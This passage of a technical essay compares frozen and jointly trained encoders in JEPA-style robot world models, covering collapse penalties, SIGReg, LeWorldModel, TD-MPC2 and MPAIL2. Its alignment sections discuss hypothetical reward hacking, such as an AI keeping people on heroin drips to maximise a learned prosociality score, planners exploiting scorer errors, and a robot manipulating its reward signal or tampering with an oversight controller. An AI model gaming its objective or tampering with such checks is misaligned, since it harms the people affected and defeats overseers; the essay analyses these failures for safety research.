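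One frozen encoder can also serve many objectives. Assran and colleagues use theirs, with small networks trained on top, to recognise actions in video and anticipate what a cook will do next, as well as to guide robots. A household robot might have separate objectives for tidying up, keeping away from people and handling fragile things. If its owner trained the encoder further to improve the tidying, the inputs to the other two objectives would change, and somebody would have to check those objectives again.

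The argument from generality comes from engineers. Zhou and colleagues ask for an encoder that is independent of the task, and Assran and colleagues treat success on many tasks as evidence that their encoder is good. The concern that goals and oversight might fall behind a changing encoder comes from the alignment discussion. The commenter who called immutability a matter of degree was evidently Roman Leventov, since he refers to a proposal from *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* as his own. He wants the more abstract levels of the world model to change so slowly that they are practically immutable within one version of the AI, with updates only between versions. He thinks even a new version every six months might be too fast, and suggests that these levels should perhaps not change much over any five-year period, because people in general would need at least that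 long to adjust to a new kind of mind.

The goal-stability case is close to an argument for freezing, but it doesn't favour borrowed encoders in particular. An encoder that was trained jointly with its predictor and then frozen permanently, as in *UniJEPA*, would give the objective module equally stable inputs. The case supports ending encoder training at a particular point, ideally before anybody attaches and tests the objective, but gives little reason to prefer one way of training the encoder before then.

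### Byrnes's frozen scorer

A stable goal is only worth having if it was right to begin with. Byrnes thinks his frozen network for rating video frames, the "Prosociality Score Model", would go badly wrong.

To build it, engineers record video and sound while an early version of the robot flails about. They pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, nearby humans feel joy, the robot is in human company, a human is praising it, and a human is in pain. The engineers combine the ratings into a weighted average, in which only the pain rating lowers the score. They then train a network to predict the score from a frame, freeze its weights and install it in the cost module.

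Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips. In their delirium they praise the AI and thank it for keeping the drip running. The people are joyful, grateful, close by and free of pain, so the module might give this scene top scores. He does not claim that a robot with this module would necessarily want to do this, but he thinks something like it is fairly likely. The network may be working as intended here, but the raters' five questions left out most of what people care about.

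His two generalisation problems concern networks that make mistakes. First, the score model learned from early recordings but will later have to score scenes unlike any of them. In his toy example, the AI finds that films of happy people score well, starts editing its own films, and discovers that certain odd textures score even better. Second, the critic learns from past costs but has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the AI has tried. Many of its options will be like this if the AI can invent new technology.

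Both networks would make some errors on unfamiliar input in any case. According to Byrnes, the AI's own search makes matters worse, because it looks for whatever scores best, and a very good score may be the result of a very large error. If every available plan has a true cost of 1, and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 10 plans will appear to cost about 0.85 on average, the best of 1,000 about 0.68, and the best of a million about 0.51.

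Liu and colleagues measured something similar in an agent with a fully frozen world model. A planner that follows the gradient of the predicted cost can lower that cost by improving the plan or by moving towards plans whose true cost the model underestimates more. In the simulated maze, the first ten steps of search cut the error after execution (the distance between the latent the robot reached and its target) from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between predicted and actual error had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

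This search exploited a flaw in the predictor, while Byrnes worries about flaws in the scorer. Liu and colleagues judged the executed plans by distance in the same frozen latent space, so their measurement could not reveal a fault in that distance, which would affect the predicted and executed errors alike. Hu and colleagues warn that a planning cost in latent space may not reflect how close an outcome is to the task's goal, for example when success depends on an object's exact position and orientation.

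One remedy is to restrict the search to plans that resemble recorded behaviour. Liu and colleagues train a network to propose such plans, directed towards the goal, and use the frozen world model to choose among them. The best of 100 proposals, with no further search, gave an executed error of 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length they tested. Byrnes sees some promise in a related idea for advanced AI, a penalty for leaving familiar territory, but expects the obvious versions to cripple the AI's ability to learn new things and do research. That would be a serious problem for an AI meant to make discoveries, though it hardly matters in a maze, where the recordings already show how to get around.

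Byrnes thinks the first problem might become less severe if the score model took latents as input instead of video frames, but he sees no reason for it to vanish. Freezing the encoder as well would stop the errors from moving. Testers could then search for nonsense inputs that score highly before deployment, knowing that whatever they find will still be there afterwards, but this would help the AI in the same way. Byrnes also doubts that a fault found in the laboratory would be easy to fix, because the network could fail on so many other odd inputs.

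### Leventov's reply

Leventov accepts much of this and proposes additions to the architecture, including an "Altruism Controller". This module tracks how much social and self-interested drives usually contribute to a plan, given the context and the level of planning. For example, economy of movement would normally decide how the robot reaches for a cupboard door, but a plan for the whole day should depend more on whether people will be happy at the end of it. If self-interested drives dominate a kind of plan that they usually don't, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level or changes the settings of the module that proposes plans.

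This might catch a robot that neglects people to keep its battery full. It would probably miss the heroin case, because the social score there is at its maximum and nothing looks unusually selfish. Leventov himself says the controller could fail or the robot could tamper with it.

Leventov's answer to the generalisation problems is more ambitious. He traces the first one to a mismatch between how people and the AI draw conclusions. He would add components to the critic that check whether a plan shows sound reasoning by human standards in ethics, psychology, physics, game theory and other disciplines. People and AIs would also have to keep their theories in these fields aligned. Leventov concedes that people disagree about these disciplines, that the work would resemble the Manhattan Project more than ordinary AI research, and that a network might not be able to learn such abstract standards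 by imitation. He also points out that humans have the same weakness, as when social media or cults exploit drives that evolved in other circumstances. He concludes that part of the solution has to come from governance and good incentives.

In the comments, a reply evidently written by Byrnes explains that he still has no idea what code would correspond to Leventov's description, even if disagreement among humans is set aside. He supposes that only one person's opinion counts, and that this person, Alice, is sure she knows when a plan shows the discipline of philosophy or physics. Leventov responds by linking to a longer post, which proposes training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model.

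Byrnes has the stronger argument. A network trained on Alice's judgements would be another learned scorer, and the planner would search out its errors too. A bad plan is less likely to satisfy a dozen scorers than one, provided that they don't all fail on the same inputs, but scorers that read the same frozen latents may well share errors.

### A goal in outdated terms

A goal can also be right when the designer states it but stop making sense once the agent understands the world differently. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its *ontology*. If the designers define the goal over the states of that model, the goal may become undefined when the agent replaces the model with a better one. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature.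 Its designers specified temperature by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may contain no atoms, so the agent has to work out what its goal refers to.

For models with a finite number of states, he proposes translating the new model's states back into the old model's. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be tables of the probabilities that action $x$ leads from one state to another in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method searches for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map $\psi$ in the other direction.

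A good pair of maps lets each model stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. Both models should also lead to similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which quantifies how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total:

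$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

If $U_0$ is the old utility function, the value of a new state is the average of $U_0$ over the old states to which $\phi$ maps it.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, started ten times from random values, found several imperfect solutions. In the best one, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one, and the middle cell is split about evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope.

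De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it isn't computationally feasible for large models. A latent of 360,000 continuous numbers is far too large for it. The method still shows what a repair would involve. If further training had only rotated the encoder's output, the old and new models would have the same structure, and a suitable $\phi$ would rotate each new latent back before the old head scored it.

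He also considers defining the goal purely by what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, since the possible perceptions stay the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, which the signal only stands in for, and because the agent might manipulate the signal. The pressure sensor and the battery gauge discussed earlier have the same weakness.

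If the encoder is frozen, the goal doesn't need to be translated, because the terms in which the designer stated it never change. The agent can still learn a fair amount. In the corridor, a frozen encoder would still recognise the right-hand end. A predictor with some memory could learn that the walk there takes one more step than expected, which would correct the agent's model of the world without changing its goal.

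An agent with a frozen encoder can't learn to see a difference that the encoder leaves out, or develop better terms for describing the world and restate its goal in them. De Blanc writes, "An agent with a fixed ontology is not a very powerful agent". He also assumes that the agent starts with a model that its programmers designed and understand, and he notes that they may not understand one that the agent has learned from experience. DINOv2's features are learned, and freezing them doesn't make them easier to understand, so a designer who uses them to define a goal still won't know exactly what they represent.

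The vocabulary may not stay fixed for long either. Terver and colleagues get their best results with a small version of DINOv2 in simulated navigation and a large version of its successor, DINOv3, in real manipulation. An owner who follows that advice and replaces one frozen encoder with the other faces de Blanc's problem all at once. The two networks produce vectors of different lengths, so the old scoring heads and stored goal embeddings won't work with the new encoder. The goal photographs would still work, but how much each difference from a photograph counts would depend on the new encoder.

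## The case for training the encoder together with the predictor

The objection to using a pretrained encoder is that the agent can't use information the encoder leaves out. In *LeWorldModel*, Lucas Maes, Quentin Le Lidec and colleagues write that a pretrained encoder avoids collapse but "limits the expressivity of representation to the pretrained encoder used". The encoder's developers chose the training images and task without this robot's task in mind, so its latents may encode little about the angle of a block on the robot's table.

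Joint training lets the agent's own recordings shape the features. As with DINO-WM, the recordings need no rewards, and the same world model can serve many goals. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used joint training for an agent called PLDM ("planning with a latent dynamics model"). It learned to predict movement in a simple two-room world, then planned using distance to a goal image as the cost. When the researchers reversed the sign of the cost, the agent planned to stay away from a pursuer, without retraining.

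The difficulty is collapse, which a frozen encoder avoids for free.

### A constant latent is perfectly predictable

A fully collapsed world model encodes every image as the same latent, so its prediction error is zero and its training loss is as low as possible. But the goal photograph has that latent too, so the planning objective is zero for every plan and the cross-entropy method cannot rank the plans.

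A partial version of the same failure is harder to notice. An encoder might record only where the walls of a room are. Its latents would differ from room to room but stay constant while the robot moves within a room, so they would be perfectly predictable and contain no information about the robot.

*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of notes from 2023, describes LeCun's proposal as requiring that training make the latents predictable from each other and that extra loss terms make them carry as much information as possible. The remedies for collapse differ mainly in how they keep the latents informative.

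### Slow-moving targets

V-JEPA 2's pretraining, described in the previous section, takes its prediction targets from a second copy of the encoder, behind a stop-gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\bar\theta$ for the copy's, each training step updates the copy by

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta+(1-m)\,\theta$$

With $m=0.99$, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the encoder at each step. If the encoder stopped changing, the copy would close half the gap in about 69 steps. Within a single step, training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction.

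This often works, but it is hard to explain why. *LeWorldModel* points out that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, so there is little theoretical assurance that it will work. Also, if the encoder and its copy both output the same constant vector for every image, no gradient pushes them away from that solution, so engineers rely on training never reaching it.

### PLDM's penalties

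PLDM instead makes collapse expensive. Sobal and colleagues adapted penalties from VICReg, an earlier method for training image encoders. The *variance* penalty looks at each of the latent's $D$ coordinates across a batch of examples:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\max\left(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\right)$$

A coordinate whose standard deviation is at least 1 incurs no penalty, while one that never varies incurs a penalty of almost 1 ($\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the gradient of the square root finite). An encoder could avoid this penalty by copying one feature into every coordinate, so a *covariance* penalty discourages coordinates from varying together.

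Neither penalty would penalize the encoder that represents only walls, since walls vary a lot across a batch. PLDM therefore has an *inverse-dynamics* term, in which a small network predicts the robot's action from two successive latents. Accurate prediction requires the latents to reflect whatever the action changed.

In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) measured how much each term matters by removing one at a time. Their library, EB-JEPA, contains small world models that can be trained on one graphics processor in a few hours. They trained an agent much like PLDM, with a further term that keeps successive latents similar, in two rooms with a randomly placed wall.

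| Term removed | Planning success |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Temporal similarity | 61% |
| Variance | 47% |
| Covariance | 46% |
| Inverse dynamics | 1% |

They attribute the last result to spurious correlations. The wall is the likely cause, since it differs between episodes but does not change within each one.

So many penalties are hard to tune. The published code for PLDM has seven loss terms with six adjustable weights, and trying ten values of each weight would take a million training runs. For its comparison, *LeWorldModel* searched 256 settings on Push-T. The best setting gave zero weight to two terms, including inverse dynamics, but the EB-JEPA agent fails almost completely without that term, so weights that suit one environment may be a poor choice in another.

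Well-tuned joint training can still work fairly well with modest data. Sobal and colleagues found that PLDM reached almost 50% success in the two-room world after training on only a few thousand recorded steps. In a separate maze environment, it was the only method they tested that performed well in unfamiliar layouts after training on five. The other methods learned to act directly, without planning through a world model, so these results don't show that PLDM's encoder was better than a frozen one.

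### SIGReg's single penalty

SIGReg, short for "sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation", replaces the collection of penalties with one. It pushes the latents in a batch to look like a sample from an isotropic Gaussian, with a variance of 1 in every direction. Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced it in *LeJEPA* (2025). They argue that this distribution minimises the worst-case error on later tasks, which is useful when those tasks aren't yet known.

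Testing the distribution of latents directly in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg tests one-dimensional projections. It picks a random direction, projects each latent onto it to get a single number $h_n$, and measures how far the $N$ numbers depart from a standard normal distribution. It then averages the result over many directions. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, if the projections onto every direction follow a standard normal distribution, the latents follow an isotropic Gaussian.

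The measurement along each direction is the Epps–Pulley statistic:

$$T=\int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{ith_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2dt$$

The average inside the bars describes the shape of the sample at frequency $t$, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is its value for a perfect bell curve. The weighting $w(t)$ sets how much each frequency counts. If the encoder has collapsed, all the $h_n$ are equal and the average has size 1 at every frequency. The bell curve's value at $t=1$ is about 0.61, so the two differ by at least 0.39 there, and total collapse always incurs a penalty, whatever constant the encoder outputs.

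*LeJEPA* claims to eliminate collapse "by design", but Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that partial collapse can go undetected at practical batch sizes. They confined batches of 256 latents to a subspace and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. With 64-dimensional latents, the SIGReg test accepted every batch that occupied only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that occupied only 32.

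Using more random directions didn't help, though larger batches did. If the latents occupy $r$ of $d$ dimensions evenly, their variance differs from one direction to the next, and the variance of those differences is

$$\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

The test has to distinguish this from sampling noise of about $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of latents. For 48 of 64 dimensions, the formula gives 0.010, while the noise is about 0.008 with 256 latents and 0.002 with 1,024.

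LeWorldModel applies the test to 128 latents of 192 dimensions at a time. With those numbers, the signal falls to the level of the noise when the latents occupy about 76 dimensions. This estimate is rough, weak signals can add up over thousands of batches, and Das and Chaudhari studied image encoders rather than world models. Still, the guarantee against collapse is strict only in the limit of infinite samples and directions, and is considerably weaker in an actual training run.

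### LeWorldModel step by step

*LeWorldModel* combines SIGReg with prediction error and nothing else. A training step on Push-T goes as follows:

1. The program draws 128 short clips from the recordings. Each has four frames, with a block of five actions between one frame and the next.
2. The encoder, a small vision transformer with about 5 million parameters, turns each frame into 192 numbers. A final projection layer removes a normalisation that would otherwise stop the latents from becoming Gaussian.
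3. The predictor, a transformer with about 10 million parameters, takes up to three latents and the actions that followed them, and outputs the next latent.
4. The program computes the loss. SIGReg uses 1,024 random directions and has a weight of 0.1:

$$L=\|\hat z_{k+1}-z_{k+1}\|^2+0.1\;\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

5. The gradient of the loss updates every weight in both networks.

Because there is no stop-gradient or slow copy of the encoder, prediction error reaches the encoder through both the latents the predictor receives and the latent it is supposed to match. Training can therefore make the input latents more informative and the target latent easier to predict, and only SIGReg stops it from making the prediction trivial.

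The two networks together have about 15 million parameters and train on one GPU in a few hours. The agent did better than DINO-WM on two of four simulated tasks and worse on the other two. On Push-T, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the PLDM with the tuned weights.

The loss has one weight that needs tuning, and success on Push-T stayed above 80% for values between 0.01 and 0.2. The design is still sensitive to other settings. Without dropout, which randomly disables a tenth of the predictor's units during training, success fell from 96% to 78%. A smaller predictor reached 81% and a larger one 87%. Adding a loss for reconstructing the image lowered success to 86%, perhaps because the encoder then stored visual detail unnecessary for planning.

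### A distance shaped by prediction

LeWorldModel and DINO-WM both plan by minimising the squared distance to the goal embedding. In DINO-WM that distance comes from general pretraining on images, while in LeWorldModel it comes from training the latents to make the robot's recordings easy to predict and to stay evenly spread in all directions. Neither term in LeWorldModel's loss includes any measure of the user's purpose.

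A simplified case shows how much the recordings can matter. For the linear encoder in the earlier lamp example, the effective objective was $(s-g)^\top M^\top M(s-g)$. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the states in the recordings, and suppose the latent has as many dimensions as the state. If SIGReg succeeds completely, the latents have covariance $M\Sigma M^\top=I$. It follows that $M^\top M=\Sigma^{-1}$, so

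$$J(s)=(s-g)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-g)$$

An object counts for more the less it moved in the recordings. If the block's position had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and the lamp's had 1 centimetre, a lamp 1 centimetre out of place would incur the same penalty as a block 10 centimetres out of place. If the owner retrained on recordings in which people moved the lamp as much as the block, the penalty for that lamp error would fall to a hundredth of what it was, even though nobody had decided that the lamp was less important.

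Real encoders are not linear, and Das and Chaudhari find that encoders trained with SIGReg don't produce truly isotropic latents. The weights in a real agent would therefore be different and harder to calculate, but the user still wouldn't have chosen them.

SIGReg keeps the overall scale of the latents steady but leaves them free to rotate, because the isotropic Gaussian it targets is unchanged by rotation.

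An experiment in *LeWorldModel* suggests which differences joint training makes large in the latent space. The researchers changed an object's colour or teleported objects to random positions partway through a recording, then measured how far the new latent was from the predicted one. Teleporting raised this "surprise" significantly in all three environments. Changing the colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This favours joint training for most robot tasks, because position usually matters more than colour. It would be a drawback if the user wanted the red block rather than the blue one.

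PLDM behaved differently in the same test, with both kinds of change raising its surprise significantly in two of the three environments. This is only indirect evidence about distances, because surprise also depends on the predictor. Still, it suggests that the choice of penalty against collapse can affect how much a change of colour counts in the agent's objective.

Good information in the latent doesn't guarantee good planning. In the two-room world, a linear readout could recover the agent's position almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latents and just as well from PLDM's, but LeWorldModel planned worse. The paper suggests the predictor or the planning procedure as the cause, but the cause could also be a distance that poorly reflects progress towards the goal. Terver and colleagues acknowledge that simple latent distances may be suboptimal for complex tasks and list learned costs as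 future work for EB-JEPA.

### Latents that vary but omit the controlled object

In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (September 2026), Zhu, Penachio and colleagues describe encoders that don't collapse but still leave out physical quantities the planner needs. They call this "physical representation laziness".

In Zhu and colleagues' test task, a white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only in response to the agent's actions. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. The researchers trained a small version of LeWorldModel on this task. They compared pairs of images by measuring the distance between the latents and how far each ball had moved, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures always agree on the order of the pairs and near 0 if they are unrelated.

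The correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, the only one the agent could control. Latent distance therefore did not indicate whether the red ball was near its target.

The encoder seems to have dropped the red ball almost entirely, which would explain the low correlation better than a faint representation like the lamp's. The readouts that Zhu and colleagues trained recovered the white ball's position almost perfectly, but the red ball's recovered position had a correlation with its true position of only 0.16 for a linear readout and 0.06 for a small neural network. If the encoder did drop the red ball, this is a lost distinction, which no objective module reading those latents could repair.

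As a result, planning succeeded in only 1.1% of trials with targets four steps away. An encoder trained with VISReg, a newer alternative to SIGReg, also ignored the red ball, so the problem isn't limited to one penalty. With six self-moving balls, the latent distances hardly reflected any of them.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a lazy encoder captures only what it needs to reduce the prediction loss. The white ball gives the latents enough variety to satisfy SIGReg, and omitting the red ball leaves less to predict. An inverse-dynamics term might well help, since the actions move only the red ball and can be inferred from the latents only if the latents track it. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, and LeWorldModel's two-term loss has no such term.

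Their own remedy is an *auxiliary head*, a small network that tries to recover the positions of important objects from the latent during training. Its error changes the encoder as well as the head, so the encoder has to keep those positions. Each label is a bounding box $b$, made up of an object's centre, width and height. If several objects look identical, there is no correct order in which to list their boxes, so the head predicts a sum over them:

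$$y=\sum_i\left[\cos(W^\top b_i),\;\sin(W^\top b_i)\right]$$

$W$ is a fixed matrix of frequencies. The sum does not depend on the order of its terms, but different arrangements of objects almost always give different sums. Another loss applies the head to predicted latents, which trains the predictor to preserve the positions too. Engineers can discard the head after training, so planning takes no longer than before.

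With the head, the correlation for the red ball rose from about zero to 0.43, and success with targets four steps away rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. The latents represented the white ball slightly less well than before. On four more familiar tasks the gains were much smaller:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With auxiliary head |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Two rooms | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Two-joint arm | 84.8% | 89.6% |
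| Moving a cube | 66.4% | 70.0% |

The ball experiment shows that a jointly trained encoder can omit what the agent controls, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Zhu and colleagues built that environment themselves and used a smaller encoder there than on the other tasks. Their distance measure also predicts success imperfectly. On the two-joint arm, the original LeWorldModel succeeded in 84.8% of trials even though the correlation was only 0.01.

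All the labels in the main experiments came from simulators, and the researchers used no real robot. The method tolerates some error in the labels. When the researchers shifted the edges of the boxes by random amounts of around 1% of the image width, success with three self-moving balls fell only from 81.2% to 75.9%. They also demonstrated a pipeline of pretrained vision models that finds and tracks objects without manual labels, but they didn't train the reported agents on its output.

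The auxiliary head brings human judgement about what matters into the encoder's training, which prediction alone doesn't do. However, it preserves only the information in the labels, and it doesn't determine how much each object should count in the planning distance. In the cube task, neither readout could recover which way the cube was facing, with or without the head, because a bounding box contains little information about rotation. If a user's goal photograph showed the cube at a particular angle, the agent would probably ignore that part of the request unless someone had labelled the angle before training.

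## Whether reward and value losses should reach the encoder

The auxiliary head in the ball experiment needed labels for the objects that mattered. An agent that learns from rewards already has a similar signal, because the error in predicting reward can push the encoder to represent the red ball. Some designers send this error back into the encoder, while others block it with a stop-gradient so that what the encoder learns doesn't depend on any particular reward.

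### The losses in TD-MPC2

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes an agent whose encoder learns from reward. Like the Push-T robot, the agent searches for plans in latent space, but it has no goal photograph. Its objective module consists of a reward head, which estimates the reward for taking a given action at a given latent, and several value networks, which estimate total future reward, with later reward counting for less. The planner adds up the estimated rewards over the next few steps, adds the estimated value at the end, and executes the first action of the plan it chooses.

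The encoder, predictor, reward head and value networks train together on one loss:

$$L=\sum_{t=0}^{H}\lambda^t\Big[\|\hat z_{t+1}-\mathrm{sg}(E(o_{t+1}))\|^2+\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)+\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_t$ and $\hat q_t$ are the estimated reward and value, $r_t$ is the reward the agent received, and $q_t$ is a target for the value. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of error in predicting categories. The agent sorts rewards and values into bins because their sizes vary widely between tasks. The factor $\lambda$ gives later steps less weight.

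The stop-gradient, written sg, applies only to the latent that the prediction must match. All the predicted latents start from the encoder's output for the first observation, so gradients from the latent, reward and value losses all reach the encoder through that output. A separate loss trains a policy, a network that suggests actions to the planner.

| Loss | Weights it changes |
|---|---|
| Error in the next latent | Encoder, predictor |
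| Error in the reward | Encoder, predictor, reward head |
| Error in the value | Encoder, predictor, value networks |
| Low value of the policy's actions | Policy only |

Hansen and colleagues want a "maximally useful model", meaning one that accurately predicts how much reward a sequence of actions will bring. Predicting every detail of future observations is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control, so their agent has no decoder.

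The value loss matters most when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot earns a reward only for putting a block in a box. The reward is zero while the gripper approaches the block, so the reward loss does little to make the encoder represent the distance between them. The value loss encourages the encoder to represent that distance because future reward depends on closing it.

However, the value target is only partly measured. It is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate from a slow-moving copy of the value networks. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the true value is 100, but only 1 of that comes from the measured reward and the other 99 from the agent's own estimate. So the encoder learns largely from estimates that may be badly wrong early in training.

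TD-MPC2 outperformed earlier agents across 104 simulated control tasks, using the same training settings for every task. The result is strong, but it compares whole agents, so it doesn't show how much the reward gradients contributed. Hansen and colleagues also included only ten tasks with image observations. On most of the others, the encoder receives numbers such as joint angles, which leave out much less than a poor image encoder might.

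A single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters, trained on 80 tasks, shows that reward-shaped training can cover many objectives at once. Every part of that agent, including the encoder, receives a learned vector that identifies the task, so the same scene can have a different latent for each task. A new task needs a new vector and further training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind but lists transfer between tasks as an open problem.

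### Fitting a score and lowering it

The losses that reach TD-MPC2's encoder all measure errors. A loss that measured how bad the current situation is would also send a gradient from the objective module to the encoder, but its effect would be very different.

Suppose the block is 2 units from its place, and the encoder multiplies that distance by a single weight $w$. The latent is $2w$, the goal's latent is 0, and the cost is

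$$C=(2w-0)^2=4w^2$$

At $w=1$ the cost is 4, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is $8w=8$. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes $w$ to $1-0.1\times 8=0.2$, and the cost falls from 4 to 0.16. A second step brings $w$ to 0.04 and the cost to 0.0064, but the block is still 2 units from its goal position. Re-encoding the goal after each step would make no difference, because its latent is 0 for every $w$.

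A planner can follow the gradient of the same cost without this problem, because it changes the action and keeps $w$ fixed. If an action shifts the block directly, a step of the same size moves it from 2 units away to 1.6, and the cost falls to 2.56. This drop is smaller than the one from changing $w$, but it comes from moving the block.

Suppose instead that somebody measures the block's distance and records that the cost of this scene should be 4. The encoder then trains on the squared error in the estimated cost, $(4w^2-4)^2$. At $w=1$ the error is zero, so the encoder doesn't change. At $w=0.2$ the estimated cost is 0.16 and the squared error is about 14.7. A gradient step of size 0.01 then raises $w$ to about 0.32, partly reversing the decrease caused by minimising the cost.

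A penalty against collapse would resist the shrinking in this example. But the penalty constrains how widely the latents spread, and an encoder with more dimensions could keep them spread out while still placing the scenes the robot often sees close to the goal.

TD-MPC2's policy loss falls as the estimated value of the policy's actions rises. If its gradient reached the encoder, training could lower the loss by mapping ordinary scenes to the latents of valuable ones. Hansen and colleagues prevent this by using the policy loss to update only the policy. An agent built on LeCun's proposal would need a similar restriction, or labels to constrain the encoder.

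### Separate modules in 2018

Even losses that measure errors may do harm if they tie the encoder to one task. In *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, Amy Zhang, Harsh Satija and Joelle Pineau argued for training the encoder on how the world behaves and not on reward, so that the agent can keep the encoder when its task changes.

Their encoder trains jointly with a forward model that predicts the next latent, a decoder that reconstructs observations, and an inverse model that infers the action, as in PLDM. The reward module is an actor-critic, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. It receives the latents through a stop-gradient, so its losses don't update the encoder.

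The paper discusses two ways to train these parts. The agent can train everything online, so the encoder shared by both modules keeps changing as the agent acts. Or the encoder can learn from recordings of random behaviour and then stay frozen while a reward module trains on top of it.

Online training can make the latent more compact and better suited to the task, because the agent's recordings concentrate on situations that matter for the task as the agent improves. But the paper attributes the instability of online training partly to the changing policy, which determines the data the encoder learns from. A stop-gradient doesn't remove this source of instability, since reward still influences the encoder through the agent's actions.

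The researchers tested both schedules on four simulated bodies that earn reward for moving forward quickly with little effort. For comparison, they trained A3C, a standard actor-critic agent with no separate model of the dynamics. The scores are average rewards over five runs.

| Body | A3C | Everything online | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 55.4 | 19.8 | 68 |
| Ant | 24.3 | 54 | 508 |
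| Hopper | 8 | 38 | 36 |
| Half-cheetah | 124.8 | 241 | 869 |

The frozen encoder did far better than online training on the ant and the half-cheetah, and about as well on the hopper. It had also been trained beforehand on 100,000 samples of random behaviour. Since every agent trained for a million episodes, the amount of extra data probably matters less than its variety and the stability of the latents.

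The transfer tests reversed the reward, so the agent had to move backwards and a more negative score was better. The tests kept the encoder and retrained only the reward module. The ant reached −908, compared with −11.8 for an A3C agent fine-tuned from the forward task and 2.2 for one trained from scratch. The corresponding scores for the swimmer were −86.3, 0.6 and −4.6.

They then restored the original reward and made the joints denser and more heavily damped. They kept the encoder and decoder but retrained the forward and inverse models. The ant scored 793, against 50 for fine-tuned A3C. When both the reward and the dynamics changed, the ant scored −366, against −50.8.

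The fine-tuned A3C agent carries over features it learned from the opposite reward, so it is roughly the right comparison for testing whether reward-free features transfer better. However, A3C had barely learned to move the ant forward, so its features may have been poor for reasons unrelated to reward. The paper also calls A3C brittle.

An encoder trained without reward needs another signal to learn which features matter. Here the inverse model seems to have provided much of that signal. Removing the inverse model cut the ant's score from 508 to 80.5, while removing the forward model cut the score to 281. This fits the later EB-JEPA result, in which planning failed almost completely without the inverse-dynamics term.

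### MPAIL2 and a reward learned from demonstrations

The reason to keep reward out of the encoder is stronger for MPAIL2, because it starts without a reward. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Tyler Han and colleagues give the robot recordings of a task done well, without actions or scores. The robot has to infer a reward from these demonstrations while it learns to act.

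The reward head $r$ scores a transition from one latent to the next. It trains to give the demonstrations higher scores than the robot's own recordings:

$$\max_r\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[r(z,z')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}[r(z,z')]$$

An extra penalty limits how steeply the score can change. As the robot improves, its recordings look more like the demonstrations, and the reward head has to rely on finer differences. The paper points out that TD-MPC2's design assumes a known, fixed reward and ties the predictor to the task.

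MPAIL2's encoder learns only from multi-step latent prediction, with a learning rate one tenth that of the reward head, value networks and policy. All parts start from random weights and train while the robot practises.

The researchers tested the agent on real robot arms, with images only 64 pixels wide and 10 demonstrations of each task (15 for the mug). They compared it with a diffusion policy that imitates the demonstrations and does receive the recorded actions. Each success rate covers three training runs with 50 trials per task.

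| Task | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, last checkpoint | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick up and place a block | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

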